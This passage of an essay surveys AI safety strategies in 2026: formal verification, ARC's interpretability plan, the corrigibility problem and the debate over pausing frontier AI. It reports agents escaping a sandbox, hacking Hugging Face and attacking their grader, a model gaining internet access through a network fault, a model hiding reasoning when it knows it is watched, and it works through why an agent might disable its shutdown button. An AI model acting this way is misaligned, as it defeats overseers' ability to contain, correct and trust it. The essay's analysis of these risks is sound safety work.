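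Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, published a new plan in May 2026. She wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

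These projects could be very useful, but their aim is much smaller than the original one. A gatekeeper would have limited what a powerful AI could do anywhere, whereas a verified firewall protects only the systems behind it. Verified containment also depends on the rules people choose. In the July 2026 test in which Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's project, AISI had deliberately left the test network connected to the internet, so a proof that the network obeyed its settings would not have protected the project.

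Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will have to trust the specifications and assumptions, so the programme is also designing ways for people to check them. One of its open questions is whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. A checker can catch a false proof, but it won't detect an important omission in a specification that an untrustworthy AI helped write.

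### What Anthropic and Theorem proved

Formal verification used to be too slow for most software. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), verifying seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs may do), took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Ammann notes that verified components such as seL4 later withstood sustained attacks by friendly hackers on real systems that used them, including a manned helicopter.

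In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem, a verification company, announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs about 123 open-source libraries. A library is code that other programs reuse, for example to open images or unpack compressed files. These libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that run the code on huge numbers of varied inputs to check for crashes. According to a Ukrainian news report, РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned the fuzz tests into specifications and wrote proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a program can call a library.

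The proofs cover test programs that use the libraries, in RISC-V machine code. They show, for example, that no input up to a set size can crash such a program with a memory error. A ten-byte input has about 10^24 possible values, too many for a fuzz test to try them all. The guarantee applies to programs that do one thing at a time, carry all their own code and run on a simulated Linux system. Rocq, a separate proof checker, confirmed the proofs.

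Some libraries could not pass at first because they had bugs. Claude fixed the bugs and wrote proofs about the new versions. One fault in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory, which is probably why ordinary testing had missed it.

The 123 libraries and seL4's 20 person-years are not quite comparable, because the proof about seL4 shows that the kernel meets its specification, while the new proofs rule out certain crashes. An image decoder could satisfy them and still produce the wrong image. But the new proofs apply to the RISC-V instructions that the processor carries out, whereas a proof about source code also relies on the compiler to translate it correctly. Most phones and laptops don't use RISC-V processors, so the guarantees don't directly apply to them.

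### Finding proofs and choosing theorems

AI now writes machine-checked proofs of major open problems, so stating the right theorem is often harder than finding a proof. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026).

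Software seldom comes with a specification as clear as the statement of the Riemann hypothesis. When the cryptography company Succinct used Claude to verify a mathematical argument, most of the human work went into the definitions and statements, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* warns that for a full cryptographic protocol, someone may have to read a thousand lines of Lean to check that they mean what the designers intended. No proof checker can do this, because the intention exists only in people's heads and in ordinary language.

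An experiment at Anthropic gives some idea of how much a correct statement of what a program should do helps. Researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 old versions of software containing 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the program should have obeyed. The model found all 21 when researchers supplied the rule and had it attempt an informal proof that the code followed it, and eight when it had to infer the rule from the code, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026).

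AI is also getting better at inferring the rules. With a different method, a general review of the code, Mythos 5 found 11 of the bugs without being given the rules, and the newer Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of these results may reflect memory, since the recent models could recall most of the bugs disclosed before 2025. But of nine bugs that no model recalled, Mythos 5.2 found five and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found none.

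Goertzel doubted that anyone could produce a safety proof for a practical system. That doubt is now much weaker for ordinary software, where the labour involved is no longer a good reason to leave important code unverified. But his objection that nobody can state friendliness precisely still stands. Code contains many clues about what its author wanted, and the author can often settle any doubt. An AI could draft a specification of friendliness from everything people have written about ethics, but people disagree about ethics, and no author can say which draft is right. Ammann's programme has begun to study how people with different interests might agree on acceptable risks. This would help with an energy grid, where they can at least measure blackouts and costs.

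### Explaining a network well enough to predict it

None of these proofs describes the inside of a large neural network, where an AI's aims would be. In many networks, each unit replaces negative numbers with zero, so it is either on or off. Once the pattern of on and off units is fixed, the network does only simple arithmetic. But 300 units can have up to 2^300 patterns, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe and too many to check one by one, and large language models have millions of units. Researchers have shortcuts that work for limited claims about small networks, but these don't supply a mathematical definition of a harmful answer.

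The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, is working on an approach between testing and proof. It wants to find mechanistic explanations, which show how a network's internal calculations produce its behaviour. Researchers would use an explanation to predict how the network will act in new situations, then use the predictions to improve its training. Paul Christiano, who returned as ARC's executive director in 2026, described the plan in *Returning to ARC*.

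According to 4o4-ai's *Competing with sampling*, ARC's current technical goal is to estimate the chance of a catastrophic output more efficiently than by running the network on random inputs. For example, a network might do something catastrophic only when 30 internal signals are all on, with each signal on for half of the inputs, independently of the others. The chance of catastrophe is then (1/2)^30, or about one in a billion. Anyone who understands the network can calculate this quickly, but someone who runs it on a million random inputs has only about a 0.1% chance of seeing a catastrophe.

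But signals in a trained network are rarely independent. If all 30 always came on together, the chance of catastrophe would be 1/2. A useful explanation therefore has to capture how signals depend on one another in a network that has far more than 30 of them.

Christiano says the plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, which he considers very likely because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one eventually. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour through training. He puts the chance of this at less than half.

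He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The work may be worth attempting as a backup, since he also sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI reaches that level. If the technical bet is wrong, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within six to 12 months, which is much faster feedback than agent foundations offered.

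Success would undermine Goertzel's suspicion that a highly intelligent system must be considerably unpredictable. It would also help with the problem that has troubled examiners of language models. Christiano gives the example of a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Its training record would look perfect, but an explanation of why it tells the truth there could reveal that it will stop once it believes training is over. Still, ARC is seeking good estimates rather than certainty, and somebody has to define a catastrophic output. The approach uses a detector to classify outputs, so even an excellent estimate of how often the detector will raise an alarm is little evidence about the harms it misses.

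### The shutdown problem

Researchers may not need to specify friendliness if they can specify a narrower property. Corrigibility, which means that a system accepts correction and shutdown, looks like a good candidate because if researchers could guarantee it, they could fix whatever else they had got wrong.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong looked for a way to design an agent that would shut down when its operators pressed a button, without trying to cause or prevent the press. The agent should also keep the button working and make sure that any agents it builds obey the button. Apart from that, it should pursue its normal goal.

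They looked for a utility function that would produce this behaviour. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes, and the agent tries to maximize its score. Suppose the agent scores 100 if it keeps working and 0 if someone shuts it down. If it thinks there is a 20% chance of shutdown, disabling the shutdown button raises its expected score from 80 to 100. If its makers instead give shutdown a score of 150, the agent has an incentive to press the button itself.

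In a more careful design, when someone presses the button, the agent receives the score it would have expected if nobody had, so here it expects 100 either way. It now gains nothing by causing or preventing a shutdown, but it also gains nothing from a working button. If maintaining the button lowers its score by one point, the agent will let it break, and it may build a successor without a button. It also plans as if nobody will ever press the button, so it doesn't prepare to stop safely in the middle of a dangerous job.

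Nobody has fully solved the problem since, but interest has revived. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) offered at least $200,000 in grants and prizes for the year, from a fund managed by MIRI researcher Max Harms. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) saw no huge leaps in the past year's publications and thought the clearest advance was perhaps Rubi Hudson's "corrigibility transformation". Like the older compensation scheme, it removes an AI's reason to resist a change. It does so by basing the AI's reward on what it would have expected to receive if it could have prevented the change without penalty.

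*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) instead proposes making corrigibility the AI's overriding objective, so that its purpose would be to help particular people (its principals) guide, correct and control it. The agent with the button resists because shutdown interferes with some other goal, and an AI with no competing goal would have no such reason to resist. But it would also have no values of its own that could lead it to refuse a cruel order. The proposal therefore makes Goertzel's worry about people seizing an AI for mass destruction more pressing.

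The goal is also hard to define exactly. In his original account, Harms wrote that an AI whose principal dies should leave a note, finish any order it was carrying out and shut down. In *Should Corrigibility Edge Cases Provoke Shutdown?*, Harms (2026) now thinks the AI should stop acting but stay aware, because if it is wrong about the death, people can correct it more easily while it is still listening. The drawback is that people have to rely on a waiting AI to stay passive, whereas one that has shut down can do no harm. Corrigibility is surely easier to specify than friendliness, but when the leading advocate of a definition is still revising what it requires in a case like this, nobody is ready to prove that a system meets it.

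Experiments might help settle the definition, but there have been few. When Harms spoke to Robert Wiblin in October 2025, nobody had trained a model to test his proposal or built a benchmark for it. The new fund then received more than 100 applications requesting about $2.5 million in total, and could support eight with a combined $132,000, according to *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1*. A cheap first experiment would train one small model to put accepting correction above everything else and another to balance it against finishing its work, then order both to stop near the end of a long task.

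## How the old arguments reappear in the debate over pausing AI

Nobody can yet prove that a powerful AI would be friendly, or even that it would let people shut it down. MIRI concludes that governments should stop everyone from building superintelligence. Goertzel wants more people to build AGI openly, and sooner. The leading AI companies want to keep building at a pace that safety research can match, pausing briefly when necessary.

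An accident in July 2026 made the question urgent. A swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the program that graded their work. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

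### MIRI's proposed halt

The proof-first position was that no one should build AGI without assurance that it would be safe, and it included a plan to provide that assurance. MIRI no longer expects anyone to provide it in time, but still supports the prohibition. In November 2025, its governance researchers, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes through the treaty's fifteen articles.

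The United States and China would sign the treaty first, and other countries would join later. It would bar developers from using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations to train a model, or more than 10^23 for post-training. Above 10^22, they would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and an international technical body could stop the run partway. GPT-4 was the first model to use more than 10^25, so any new model would have to use less than a tenth as much as GPT-4 did. People could keep using the models they already have.

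Nobody can count operations from a distance, so inspectors would track chips. Countries would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored buildings. If each chip does 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about four years to reach the 10^24 limit, so one small hidden cluster poses little threat. A hundred such clusters working together could reach the limit in two weeks. The draft also restricts research on training across many sites, more efficient chips, and better training methods.

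To catch cheating, the technical body would monitor chip factories, protect whistleblowers and inspect suspicious sites at short notice, and both governments would use their own intelligence services. If a country or company tried to build superintelligence, signatories could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, attack its facilities with cyber or military force. A country could leave after a year's notice, and the others could use that year to make sure it kept no means of building superintelligence. The executive council would review any attack, but it decides unanimously, so it's hard to see how it would settle a dispute between its first two members.

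Soares told the Brazilian magazine Exame, in *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), that governments should treat advanced chips like the material for nuclear bombs. He thought a deal between the United States and China would be enough to stop any company or other country from going ahead alone.

MIRI can propose this largely because Yudkowsky was wrong in 2011 to think that a small team with a few insights could build AGI in a basement, where no inspector would have found it. Frontier training turned out to need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

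That advantage may not last. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, then after four years a legal run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 8 × 10^25 today, well beyond the threshold GPT-4 was first to cross. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such advances could make their plan less effective, which is why they want to restrict research as well as training. But research is harder to detect than a data centre, which uses a lot of electricity, so verification would have to rely on interviews and informers. If Goertzel is right that AGI needs a different architecture, a project like Hyperon might never approach the training limits, and only the research restrictions would apply to it.

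### Goertzel's case for speed and openness

In 2010 Goertzel predicted that people would not halt technological progress voluntarily. He still considers a halt nearly impossible and thinks an attempt would concentrate control of AI in the hands of whoever enforced it. He would rather have many groups develop AGI openly and quickly on systems that no single company or government controls.

MIRI's draft gives him good reason to worry about control. A council that might never have more than two members would decide how much computing power everyone else could use to train AI, and which research was legal. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan creates some openings for authoritarian rule, though they think the present course creates more. They have a point, since a few companies with enormous budgets already lead the field. Openness would spread control only if open projects could keep up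 with those companies.

Goertzel and Pitt's 2012 argument for starting while computers were slow is no longer much of a reason to hurry, but it suggests a problem with pausing. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year during a five-year halt, developers would have 32 times as much computing power when it ended, and progress could then be very sudden. MIRI could answer that the chips would be in monitored buildings, so the authorities could allow larger training runs gradually, but this would work only if the treaty stayed in force after development resumed.

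Whether openness makes AI safer depends partly on how many developers can build something dangerous. Suppose five can, and each independently has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is about 10%. If openness raises the number of developers to 50, the chance rises to about 64%. To bring it back to 10%, openness would have to reduce each developer's risk to about 0.2%.

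Goertzel could reply that the risks aren't independent, because developers who share code also share fixes, and that many well-behaved AIs could restrain a bad one. But he and Pitt conceded that this restraint would fail in a hard takeoff, and if AI rises beyond human level very fast, as he now forecasts, a community of well-behaved AIs would have little time to form. His old fear that someone might seize an early AGI and use it for mass destruction is also a reason for caution, since anyone could download an openly released AGI without having to steal it.

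The case for openness is much stronger for research than for model weights. A company can publish its alignment methods and let outsiders repeat its experiments without releasing a model's weights, which it could never recall. This would correct one of the main weaknesses of safety research at private companies, and MIRI would have little reason to object as long as the methods didn't also make models more capable.

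### Pacing instead of stopping

In his first essay, Amodei wrote that companies should slow down enough to align and safeguard each model, but not halt training. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to allow whether or not others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and speed limits, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with China. According to *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* in The Indian Express, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind backed the idea.

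In 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Amodei thought a pause made little sense then, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models.

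Goertzel's 2010 plan followed the same order and allowed for a pause after researchers had studied early systems. The companies now face the choice of whether to pause, but they lack the solid theory he expected them to have by this point.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for legislation. The most novel is a speed limit on AI that builds AI. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic already keeps each new frontier model out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

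A 90-day wait would allow only about four generations of models a year, however good AI became at designing its successor. That would prevent the ever-faster cycle Yudkowsky described in 2008. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26. Neither rule limits how much each generation improves on the last, and Goertzel's work on self-modifying systems suggests that one very large change can do more harm than many small ones.

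Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI objects that slowing down would only delay superintelligence. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he calls for a worldwide ban and points to a bill that British MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. Miotti is right if alignment will remain unsolved however much time the companies gain, but a delay could prevent extinction if another year or two is enough to solve it, as Amodei hopes.

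### The argument for being first

Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks safe AI is possible, or how Anthropic would find out in time if it wasn't. He also wanted Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined.

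The argument that careful people should build AGI first is older than any of these companies. The Singularity Institute once hoped to build a Friendly AI before somebody else built an unfriendly one, and critics such as Wei Dai think the laboratories are repeating its mistake. In September 2026 Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, published "You can't do safety from second place", which Shapira (2026) lists in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*.

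Amodei denies that Anthropic's strategy is to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He wants a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's good practices. For example, when recruits join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He acknowledges that this works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Anthropic also learns from the models it sells, whereas the institute planned to have a theory before it built anything.

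Whether joining the race reduces the danger depends on how much it speeds everyone up. Suppose a careless company has a 20% chance of causing a disaster if it builds superintelligence first, and a careful one has a 10% chance. If the careful company enters and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20% to 15%. But if the competition makes both companies hurry and raises each one's risk by half, the overall risk is 22.5%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

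Yudkowsky and Soares reject these numbers. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, an essay on their book's website, argues that researchers understand so little about AI that good intentions won't affect the outcome. On that view, both companies' risks are close to 100% and it doesn't matter which one gets there first. The argument for being first therefore needs evidence that a careful company's methods will work on superintelligence. So far, the companies have evidence only about weaker models.

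### What the companies did in 2026

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it improved its security and monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that the upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks.

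On 20 September a research model in training used a fault in the network's settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra and now trained frontier models without live internet access.

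The pauses show that a company will accept costs and delays for safety. They don't refute Goertzel's prediction, because each lasted days or weeks and other companies kept working. In September, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman discussed a voluntary pause with rival laboratories at a staff meeting, but Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement might be difficult. Goertzel had also said in 2012 that stopping someone's project takes an ironclad argument or a great deal of hysteria. He didn't mention accidents, which were the reason OpenAI paused.

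OpenAI itself decided when it was safe enough to proceed. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that safety testers found OpenAI's model Astra recognized about half of their tests as tests and wrote down much less of its reasoning when it knew someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it. Rodriguez also points out that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

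In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. On 18 November, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organizers cited that decision, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The signers included both safety researchers and people who want faster AI development. Twelve days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

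Anthropic slowed down after it had stopped promising to. The delay rebuts the claim that it will never give up time for safety, but not the complaint that it dropped its promise. Without a commitment, outsiders have nothing to hold the company to, and it can end a delay whenever it wants.

One of the better arguments against pausing alone comes from MIRI researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander's argument against such pauses, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes a way to limit the loss. One company would stop frontier training, move its staff to alignment and products, and start again if its rivals didn't follow. Irving thinks this could be easier than getting companies to promise in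 advance that they will stop if others do, because such a promise would oblige them to act on ambiguous evidence about one another.

Independent evaluators could reduce that ambiguity, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that they would stay independent. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the law requires banks to admit those supervisors. Karpf expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the employees they work beside to end up applying for jobs at the companies they evaluate. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have so far not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A law could require access and an independent source of pay, though evaluators would still need someone with the power to act on their findings.

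### What governments have agreed to

President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while seeking its cooperation on safety.

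The two governments have agreed on a little. In September 2026 they set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. After their talks in Shenzhen in November, Trump said he and President Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI under human control.

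According to MIRI's summary, countries could work toward its treaty in stages. They would begin with simple promises and domestic records of chips, then add secure channels between officials, and only later negotiate limits on training that each side could verify. The incident channel is a modest start on this sequence. But MIRI would prefer a faster route. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, advises against steps that only preserve the option of stopping later, because the situation may not become clearer before it is too late.

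Public opinion gives MIRI some reason for hope. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly. Four in five want the government to keep safety rules even if the rules slow development. But Congress would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a presidential veto, and people who support safety rules might still oppose a treaty that could last decades and authorize military attacks.

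Goertzel's prediction has therefore held so far, but the evidence for it is limited, because countries seldom restrict a technology before they are frightened of it, and officials have taken this danger seriously for only a few years. A much worse accident could quickly change their minds. It could also lead each government to take over its own AI companies and race harder, which would concentrate control in the way Goertzel fears.

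### What researchers would do with the time

Amodei wants a year or two more before models become critically dangerous. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for more reliable operations, better alignment, more testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. All of this builds on work that companies already do, some of which has produced measurable results. If Yudkowsky is right that success on weak systems is little evidence about strong ones, a year or two of the same work would not be enough.

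Scher and colleagues expect that a halt might have to last for decades. Goertzel would object that people learn about AI by building it, so researchers under a halt would run out of things to learn. But much research could continue under MIRI's limits. Training typically takes about six operations per weight for each token, so Anthropic's training on 3 million tokens of ethical advice would need about 2 × 10^19 operations on a model with a trillion weights. That is roughly one five-thousandth of what the draft allows for post-training. Researchers could repeat and vary that experiment thousands of times without permission. Large reinforcement learning runs, where models learn to cheat for rewards, would be harder to study.

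A halt would also stop researchers from testing whether their methods work on stronger models. They could study today's systems thoroughly, but they would need a theory to predict what more capable ones would do. As in 2013, MIRI would be trying to understand a kind of AI that did not yet exist, but it would now have real models to test ideas on and no competitor about to build that AI first. Its mathematicians ran out of time before, and a halt would give them more, though nobody knows how much they need.

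The companies' approach has the opposite fault. They can test each method on a stronger model only by building that model, and one of those models may be the first that people can't control. Amodei's waiting period of 60 or 90 days would help little here unless researchers used it to predict how the next model would behave and then checked their predictions.

### Who decides when to start again

Goertzel's question about who must accept the assumptions behind a proof now applies to ending a pause. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Before a pause ends, MIRI wants humanity's understanding of AI to change drastically and security to be good enough to keep AI out of reckless hands. Neither the statement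 nor MIRI specifies what experiment or theorem would be enough.

Companies have more definite procedures, but they apply the procedures themselves. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally each would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind aviation and nuclear engineers use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because new abilities bring new and complicated behaviour. It also wrote in November that it could not yet rely fully on alignment to prevent harm during research, so its case for resuming depends heavily on containment and monitoring. Those measures may be adequate for today's models, but a company that expects its models to become better than people at computer security can't count on them for much longer.

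Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, suggest that governments define in advance how much automation of AI research would be dangerous. A company that crossed the threshold would have to move resources from its riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are unsure whether such pacing would do more good than harm, but they want the means to be ready. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks a pause may be necessary within six to 12 months, and wants outside experts to start measuring how much AI speeds up research and how companies divide their computing power.

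The same method could set the terms for ending a pause. Before the pause began, the company and its critics would agree on which tests a model had to pass, who would run them, and what result would extend the delay. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its six-week delay if it is not satisfied by January. Publishing the standard beforehand would let others judge whether the company had declared it met for good reasons or because a competitor had released something better.

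MIRI has doubted that regulators could recognize when superintelligence had become safe to build. Soares has suggested avoiding that judgement by first improving human intelligence or copying human brains in software, since the risks would be lower and success easier to recognize. Either would take far longer than any pause a company has tried. The treaty would have to last through many changes of government, though any member could leave with a year's notice.
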